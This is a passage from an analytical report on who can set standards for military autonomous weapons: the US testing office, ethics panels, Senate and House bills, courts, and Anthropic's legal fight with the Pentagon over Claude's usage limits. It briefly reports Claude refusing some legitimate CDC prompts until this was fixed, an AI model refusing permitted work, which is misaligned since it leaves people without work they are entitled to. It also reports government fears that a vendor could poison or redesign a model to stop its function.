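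GAO concluded that the cuts had increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This finding concerns the smaller office's capacity, and the number of faults it has missed may not become clear until the weapons have been used for years.

The public has also lost access to the office's unclassified annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Warren's office. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of each report, but this requirement did not prevent the removal of old reports from the website.

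To protect the office, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to require the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the legal duties. The next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported, while a Senate committee was proposing to give the office new duties for autonomous weapons. Congress sets the budget, so the cut is not final, but the request shows that the requirement does little to restrain a secretary who can decide how much money is enough.

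Congress wrote the director's duties into law but let the secretary decide how many people would carry them out. This left a gap in the office's independence that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did not have. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

The testing office assesses whether weapons are effective, suitable for use, survivable and lethal in realistic conditions. For the launcher-hunting drone, it could measure how often the drone dives on a lorry and how quickly an operator can call it off while the link is working. Even at full strength, though, the office would not settle how much human judgement is enough, so someone else would have to decide whether those results justify a two-hour search.

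### Ethics advisers

Ethics advisers are free to discuss that kind of decision, but the three best-known defence bodies have mostly stayed at the level of principles.

The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outside technology experts that advises the Pentagon. The board, then chaired by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, spent 15 months developing principles for military AI at the department's request. It consulted more than 100 people, including retired generals and human rights lawyers, read almost 200 pages of public comments and held a wargame that used classified information. In October 2019 it issued five principles and 12 recommendations, none of them binding, as Breaking Defense reported.

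The first principle was that people "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for AI systems. The board kept the Pentagon's phrase without defining it and avoided the question of when an algorithm might decide to kill. Michael McQuade, a board member, explained that the board was as concerned with non-combat uses as with weapons.

The members argued over the off switch. A draft called for systems that could "disengage or deactivate" if they behaved in unintended ways. The computer scientist Danny Hillis insisted on mentioning people. The final text called for "human or automated" disengagement, so a machine that shut itself down would satisfy the principle.

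On this advice, the Pentagon adopted a version of the five principles in February 2020. Since 2023, senior reviewers have had to check that an autonomous weapon's developers plan to follow them. These changes gave officials more to verify, on matters such as reliability and traceability, but did not change the standard for human judgement.

France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, set up the Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020 with civilian and military members. In an opinion of April 2021, the committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined roughly as weapons that could change their own operating rules and exceed their commanders' limits. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions on command, control and training.

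Parly had already ruled out fully autonomous killing in a 2019 speech, so the committee only confirmed the main decision. It may have had more influence on where the line between fully and partially autonomous weapons falls, and French diplomats later argued for a similar distinction in Geneva. The line is generous, since a drone that searches a large area for launchers but stays inside it would probably be permitted.

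The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel, which a senior civil servant chaired, includes academics, people from industry and defence officials. It advised on the ethical principles that the ministry published in June 2022, but it has no power to make decisions. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the ministry to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons and to publish its agendas and minutes. The panel may well have improved the principles, but without a record of what it advised and what the ministry rejected, outsiders can't tell whether it changed a decision.

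A ministry that asks for advice on broad principles can accept nearly all of it without giving up a weapon. If advisers had to give an opinion on a particular drone before its approval, both they and the ministry would face a harder test.

### What a stronger reviewer would need

None of these bodies has all five parts of independence.

| | Appointment | Budget | Access | Power to block | Right to publish |
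|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US military lawyers** | The departments that buy the weapons | The same departments | Programme documents, including classified ones | An adverse opinion can prevent a purchase | None; records are classified |
| **Swedish delegation** | Government | Government | Agencies must report all projects and supply the test data | None; agencies can appeal | Unclassified documents available on request |
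| **US testing office** | President and Senate | Secretary requests, Congress decides | Wide, but staff lost the test database for about two months | Approves test plans but cannot stop a purchase | Unclassified reports required, but removed from its website |
| **Defense Innovation Board** | Pentagon | Pentagon | Experts, hearings and a classified wargame | None | Published its principles |
| **French ethics committee** | Minister | Ministry | Depends on the ministry | None | Opinion on autonomy is public |
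| **British ethics panel** | Ministry | Ministry | Depends on the ministry | None | Ministry decides |

Of the reviewers, the American lawyers have the most influence over purchases and are also the closest to the buyers. A government could combine the better features of several bodies. It could choose members from several professions and require the armed forces to report every project, as Sweden does. It could also let the reviewer attach binding conditions, as the Dutch do, so that the reviewer could approve the launcher-hunting drone for an area of ten square kilometres instead of accepting or refusing it outright.

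Compulsory reporting should cover fast-track programmes, prototypes used in operations and significant software updates. Otherwise the armed forces could avoid review by choosing a different purchasing route. New evidence of harm should also reopen an approval automatically. Article 36 drew this and several other lessons about other kinds of regulation from joint work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

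The testing office's experience suggests putting staff numbers or a minimum budget into law and letting the head of the body decide whom to hire. GAO also suggested that Congress consider a Pentagon-run store for test data, so that the end of one contract could not cut off access, and additional secure rooms for work on classified programmes. Reviewers need such rooms to read the secret test reports on a weapon.

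Smaller countries could not afford all of this alone. Belgium already uses other states' test results where it can get them. Allies could also share the cost of trials, but Buchan notes that a buyer may not rely on another state's review, so each would still have to reach its own legal conclusion.

The power to block is the most difficult part to design. An elected government has a fair claim to the final decision, and under *Slaughter*, an American reviewer with executive power probably could not be protected from dismissal. As a compromise, the reviewer could recommend limits that take effect unless the secretary personally overrules them in writing, with reasons, and sends a copy to Congress within a few days. The secretary could still put the drone into service with a larger search area in an emergency, but the reviewer's objection would be on record. American courts might still treat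 setting such limits as executive power, in which case the reviewer could only advise and the secretary would have to respond to each recommendation.

Such a reviewer would also need a more specific rule than "appropriate levels of human judgment", or its members would have to set the maximum search area themselves.

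## Standards written by a legislature

A legislature could write a more specific rule itself. In the United States, an act of Congress outranks any Pentagon directive, so the secretary of defense could not relax a limit set by law unless Congress voted to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this argument in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the armed services committees.

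If Congress copied "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the Pentagon could not delete the phrase, but it would still interpret it. It could decide, for example, that a drone searching 100 square kilometres for rocket launchers meets the standard. One interviewee told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". A legal maximum search area of ten square kilometres would leave much less to interpret.

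In 2005 Congress limited military interrogators to the techniques listed in an Army field manual, which the Army itself could revise. A 2015 law then required the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Congress could require the same notice for Directive 3000.09, so that the public would see a weaker standard before it applied.

### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried for the first time to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It did so in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that authorises military spending and sets defence policy. Section 1647 of the draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" with "appropriate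 human oversight". It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

The draft also has more concrete requirements, which the Arms Control Association summarised. The table applies them to the Army drone that searches for launchers when jamming cuts its video link.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the drone | Who would judge compliance |
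|---|---|---|
| **Human supervision** during the mission | An operator watches while the link works | Secretary of defense |
| **Means to intervene or terminate** the use of force | An abort command, which jamming may block | Secretary |
| **Fail-safes** that enable manual control | The drone returns control when the link recovers | Secretary, with evidence from the testing office |
| **Monitoring data** for the people in control | Position, status and current target on the operator's screen | Secretary |
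| **Records** of target-selection data and logic | A log of why it took a vehicle for a launcher | Secretary, although investigators could check the log later |
| **Review** before development and fielding | Much the same checks as now, but required by law | Pentagon officials |
| **Realistic testing** against an adaptive enemy | Trials with disguised launchers and real lorries | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
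| **Incident repository** | Entries for wrong targets, odd behaviour and near misses | Presumably the Pentagon, which would hold the data |

The secretary must ensure supervision and means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision only "when appropriate given system design". The Army could argue that supervision is not appropriate in the search mode because it designed that mode to work without a link. The records and the incident repository may be more useful, because they would preserve evidence that someone outside the Pentagon could examine later. But a drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit its log first, which is difficult under jamming.

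The testing director is the most independent judge in the table and gives Congress a separate opinion of test results, but the Pentagon has cut the director's staff.

The draft divides the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels without really defining it. Level 1 covers weapons that pose "little to no risk" to human life or safety if they malfunction, and Level 2 covers weapons that pose a moderate to high risk. The launcher-hunting drone would clearly be Level 2, but because the levels measure danger, the Army could not use that classification to determine how long the drone may search on its own.

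### The Coons–Reed bill

The committee's text largely follows a bill that senior Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced on 8 June. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), contains the same two levels. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), describes the levels as scaling human oversight to risk, but the bill imposes the same duties for Level 1 and Level 2 weapons. The bill called for "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which the committee softened to "appropriate" oversight.

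In some respects the Coons–Reed bill is stricter than Directive 3000.09. The Army would need approval before building a prototype, whereas it can now wait until formal development. Approvals would expire after three years, and weapons that had been exempt under the directive would need review. The testing director's duties would apply to every purchasing route, including the fast-track programmes that now mostly fall outside the director's oversight. The bill has no general waiver of the review for urgent military need.

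In other respects the bill is looser than the directive, which requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering alone would approve development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before approving fielding. The under secretary for policy would no longer have a say. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon, which might include a drone with retrained recognition software, would count as approved. The research under secretary could also waive an updated legal review during a conflict "for longer than one year". As written, that clause sets no maximum, though it may be a drafting error for "no longer than".

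The most unusual provision concerns weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The secretary could exempt one from the bill's policy and review rules after:

- completing a review of it;
- finding it safer and more reliable for the job than approved weapons under continuous human supervision;
- telling the congressional defence committees how the military would use it;
- waiting 30 days without an objection from any of those committees.

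The Army could therefore use the drone's search mode if it made fewer mistakes than a supervised drone. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports on a memo with the same idea, a request for human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". People who think a human should decide to kill even if software is more accurate would reject this idea. The exemption also removes the bill's special testing duties, although it would be sensible to keep monitoring a weapon exempted for its reliability.

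The right to object would give the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers a power to block, which most bodies in this field lack. That power may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber overrule an executive decision, because Congress can normally change legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. A single committee has an even weaker claim to that power. Presidents often treat such clauses as duties to notify, but officials who depend on a committee for next year's funding have good reason to respect its objections.

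### The rival bills

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats, proposed requirements for human judgement in the use of force. Kelly's version is the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). The Arms Control Association reported that the committee adopted substantial parts of their proposal, which may explain why the committee's text includes an incident repository and a list of human controls that the Coons–Reed bill lacks. Small Wars Journal wrote that Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", effectively overriding the president's June order to update the directive. That seems too strong, because the secretary would still decide how much human involvement was appropriate.

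Senators Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Adam Schiff of California introduced separate proposals. The committee's text is less specific about protection from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills. The committee's text bans using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, and it covers the Pentagon's use of AI more generally.

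Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines autonomous weapons much more broadly. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires a weapon to select *and* engage them. A fire-and-forget missile could fall under the broader definition because it engages on its own, even though a person chose the target. Such a law would be harder to avoid by relabelling a weapon but would also require reviews of many familiar weapons.

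In July, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett proposed a simpler rule. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), intentional lethal use would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because any one of these would be enough, a commander could satisfy the rule with general oversight and never approve an individual strike. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) refers to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which is no clearer than the Pentagon's phrase.

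The bill's other main requirement is more definite. For five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, except in missile defence. An inspector could find out whether they had done so, but the check would help only if the other source was accurate. The outdated database that listed the school in Minab as part of a military base could have counted as a non-AI source.

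### From committee to negotiated text

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The full Senate did not take it up that summer. On 14 July a motion to limit debate on whether to take up the bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Its committee's version would require guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that ranks targets for a staff officer, which the present directive probably does not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned,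 Autonomous Systems* reports that the House committee also wanted a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Committees in both chambers therefore favoured some record of failures, which made it one of the easier provisions to agree on.

In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put robust limits in the final bill. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. The House also released a version that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

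None of the June provisions had become law by then. The committee's announcement does not mention them, so it does not show whether section 1647 survived the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists sections on the availability of the testing office's annual reports and on a repository for test and evaluation. Judging by their headings, these sections respond to two of the office's problems, the reports missing from its website and its staff's loss of access to test data.

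### What the Pentagon already has to report

Before 2026, Congress had already required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, waivers of the senior review, and the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the waiver rule among the most important AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to Lawfare, section 1061 of the act also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis.

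These duties help legislators ask better questions, but the Pentagon generally reports after it has decided. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the launcher-hunting drone, the Army could send it to the front while the committees were still arranging a briefing. Congress could then restrict money for the drone or for something the secretary values more, but that takes months and needs a majority. Senators tried this with Hegseth's travel budget over the Minab findings.

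### The House of Lords asks for a definition

Britain's Parliament has tried to get the defence ministry to define autonomous weapons. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. The government had said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But the ministry had no working definition of such a weapon, so nobody outside it could check that assurance.

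In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a definition. It suggested defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further involvement by an operator. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life and a larger role for Parliament in decisions about these weapons.

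In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition. It instead promised "context-appropriate human involvement" and pointed out that states had not agreed on a definition internationally. That is a fair concern in negotiations, where a country that commits itself early may have to change its position later, but a weaker reason for having no domestic definition, which the ministry could revise as the talks in Geneva progressed.

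The inquiry could not overrule the ministry, because a Lords committee can only recommend and a British government usually has the Commons majority to stop an unwelcome bill. The ministry did refuse publicly and give reasons, which is more than the Pentagon has done for any individual senior review. American committees have more power because they write the defence bill, though in June 2026 the Senate committee also left the central phrase without a real definition.

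### Command powers, rigidity, politics and secrecy

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and a president could object that Congress may not direct how troops fight. When George W. Bush signed the 2005 limits on interrogation, he issued a statement reserving his powers as commander-in-chief. But the Constitution also lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules to govern them. Rules on which weapons the Army may buy, how it tests them and what records it keeps seem well within those powers. A law that required an operator to approve every strike in a battle would be more open to challenge, because it would come closer to directing the fighting.

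A more practical problem is that legislated standards can be too rigid. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposed that the law give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. In the illustrative model described earlier, where the best review takes 62 seconds and prevents seven-eighths of the expected harm, a five-second review would prevent only about 15% of it. Yet a five-second delay could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. The group would therefore exclude time-critical defence and let operational commanders waive the minimum. The exclusion makes sense, but the waiver would put the deploying force back in charge of granting exceptions.

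Congress can write laws that are flexible but still set specific requirements. The five-year limit on the House proposal for non-AI checks would force legislators to re-examine the technology. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so it could correct a badly chosen figure fairly quickly. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to set its own maximum search areas and times for different surroundings, publish them where secrecy allows, and report every exception. The military would then supply the expertise and have to commit itself to figures that others could check.

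A yearly bill also exposes the standard to unrelated disputes. In July, the House attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act to its defence bill. Kelly voted against the Senate committee's bill even though it contained his provisions, partly because of its $1.15 trillion price, according to Small Wars Journal. Democrats wrote most of the Senate proposals, and a rule may not last if one party sees it as a rebuke to its own president. There is some evidence of wider support, since the committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language and Barrett co-sponsored the House bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and members of either party may dislike a department that keeps them uninformed.

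Secrecy limits what legislators can do with the information they receive. The Senate committee debated its bill in closed session. A member who learned from a classified report that the Pentagon had approved a dangerous drone could not simply tell the public, so voters would struggle to judge whether that member had done enough. Legislators can still keep the rule public and require unclassified totals of approvals, refusals and waivers, which would reveal little about any particular weapon.

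### Why courts rarely settle the matter

Judges usually settle part of what a law means, but American judges have mostly stayed out of disputes over military force. After the United States destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory with missiles in 1998, the factory's owners sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 as a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by relatives of Yemenis killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but she wrote separately that congressional oversight "is a joke".

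A lawsuit over an autonomous weapon would face other obstacles. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, which would exclude most campaigners, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue the executive for ignoring a law. The main statute for challenging federal agencies does not apply to "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The government can also ask a judge to keep out evidence that would reveal state secrets, which could include the weapon's targeting logs.

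More precise laws would make it easier for judges to decide cases about autonomous weapons. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a case about passports, the Supreme Court held that judges can interpret a statute and rule on its validity even when the subject is foreign policy. A judge could compare a drone's search area with a legal maximum, but would have little basis for ruling that a general had misjudged the "appropriate" level of human judgement. Even with a precise law, the family of a driver killed in the search area would need to find a way to bring the case to court. Companies that sell to the Pentagon can do this more easily, because a lost contract is a concrete injury.

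## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, sued the Pentagon. The company had forbidden the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and it lost its place as a supplier after refusing to drop the ban. A contract term like this is an outside standard because the deploying force doesn't write it. But it covers only one company's product, and the force can avoid it by buying from another supplier.

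### How a contract limit works

Suppliers usually list forbidden uses in a usage policy that the customer agrees to. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon used Claude through other contractors' platforms, and those contractors agreed to the policy too.

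Anthropic had almost no way to discover a breach. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool in the military version assigned to them, and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If the Army had built Claude into the drone that hunts for rocket launchers, Anthropic might have learned of it from a contractor or a newspaper, perhaps after a strike. It could then have complained, sued or withheld the next version.

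A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its two military limits partly through safeguards built into Claude. But in the court record, which is better evidence, the government did not dispute that the military policy was a "purely contractual limit".

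OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, keeps more control over its product. Under the deal described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only on cloud servers. The company runs software that checks for forbidden uses, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the department. It can also end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

The cloud requirement would force the launcher-hunting drone to use other software for its search mode, because the drone cannot reach a distant server when jamming cuts its link. But a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud, and if no person chose them, it would be autonomous under the American definition. OpenAI therefore goes too far when it concludes that its deal could not power fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model on the device itself.

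### The dispute over Claude

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a security problem. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new platform, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

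Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in December 2025. Michael's post makes him one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

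Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He promised to help the department move to another supplier if it wished. He also pointed out that its two threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

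Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams and DW. "Involvement" could mean very little, because a commander who sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres is involved in whatever it attacks. The statement may therefore be further from Anthropic's position than it sounds.

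On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close".

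Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation, although the department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He objected to Anthropic's terms, to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to the use of its software in the raid.

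### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In her order, Lin (2026) stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers.

The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version, but it had no evidence of such a plan. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from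 all business with Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the other designation, which rested on a broader 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend that designation (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

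Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. They held that the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" a redesign that would stop Claude from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

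Both courts left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The appeals ruling also lets the department use a supplier's openly stated limits as part of the evidence that the supplier is a national security risk. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation, Bot Mutiny reported.

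On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the start of December 2026, then, the California designation was void, but the other designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work.

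### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI says one of its "red lines" is that its technology may not be used to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause is narrower. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

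The law has no explicit rule on how closely a person must control a weapon, so the clause depends mainly on department policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so the department could argue that its policy never requires "human control" in the clause's sense. Even on a more generous reading, the clause would permit a drone that the Pentagon's own reviewers had approved.

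OpenAI says that the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, arguing that "lawful" normally means lawful when the customer acts, and that parties who want to preserve older rules write a special "freezing clause". The published text contains no such clause. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing that they read as describing existing policy, not making a promise.

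Some of the precedents Howard and Versweyveld cite fit the case poorly. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a promise of free rail travel because Congress had since banned free passes. But a looser directive would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to keep a person in control. The department could probably promise to follow the directive's 2023 text whenever it used OpenAI's models, but the contract would have to include that promise, and the published language doesn't clearly do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom they quote, pointed out that the department could change its own policies "whenever it wants". Three months later, the president ordered it to update the directive.

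The clause therefore sets little or no standard of its own, but it may give OpenAI a way to help enforce the directive. If the Army ignored the directive, OpenAI could treat this as a breach of contract and withdraw its model, a power that outsiders don't otherwise have over an internal order. OpenAI's technical restrictions may constrain the military more than the clause does, as long as the contract keeps them in place.

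Suppliers can negotiate more specific terms. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms on domestic surveillance that rule out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially bought data. It announced no similar change on weapons.

Much less is public about Google and xAI, which, like OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements of up to $200 million each in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Many were heavily redacted, and the only contract for classified networks among them was OpenAI's. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their company in February for limits like Anthropic's.

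### A vendor's veto or a maker's warning

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in the appeals case, argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. A company could also change its limits for reasons unrelated to safety, and soldiers might discover in a crisis that their software no longer did what they needed.

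Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, Anthropic would have both written the standard and granted exceptions to it. Calling the company would be unworkable for a ship under missile attack, but the two sides could have solved that by agreeing on exceptions in advance, for example for missile defence.

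Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He based his case for the ban largely on what Anthropic knew about its product, telling Michael in January that the proposals came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer can normally decline to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe. Anthropic tried to do this through a condition on a product it had already supplied, which gives the customer more reason to worry about being cut off.

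A supplier's knowledge of its model is also limited. Anthropic knows how Claude tends to fail, but the Pentagon tests each version and sees how it performs in military work. A finding that Claude chooses the wrong target too often would justify a ban until the model improved. It would not settle how large an area an operator may let a more reliable model search. A software company has no better claim to decide that than the military does, and it has a weaker claim than an elected legislature.

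But where Congress has set no specific limit, "any lawful use" lets the department, rather than voters, decide how much human judgement a lawful use requires. Anthropic's ban was independent of that decision, but it was vague. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". The Army could have argued that its drone was not fully autonomous, because an operator marks the search area and watches until the link fails.

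### Money and other suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a commercial interest when judging the other's terms. OpenAI gained a classified contract as Anthropic was losing one, and claimed that its safeguards were better than Anthropic's. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep its limits, which suggests that it took them seriously, though a reputation for caution may also help it win other customers.

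A supplier that polices its own customer has a conflict of interest, much as Boeing's deputised employees did. Biddle found that the 2025 agreements provide for the companies and the department to exchange information, so their relationship is closer than an ordinary software sale. OpenAI's engineers might notice a forbidden use, but their employer could lose the contract if they reported it, and secrecy rules would probably keep them from telling the public.

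The Pentagon can also look for a more willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If each of the four companies with 2025 agreements had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of insisting on a ban, and each decided independently, the chance that all four would insist is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because each company watches what happens to the others. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its agreement with the Pentagon was worth. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

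Switching AI models takes time, which gives a supplier some bargaining power. The Pentagon allowed its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and some contractors had to redesign products that relied on it. A company has more bargaining power if its model is unusually capable. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use it.

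The Army may not need any of these companies for the launcher-hunting drone, though. The drone has to recognise vehicles from the air, which specialised image-recognition software can do without a general language model. A ban in Claude's usage policy would not apply to that software, but a law on autonomous weapons would cover the drone regardless of who wrote its code.

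## Standards agreed between states

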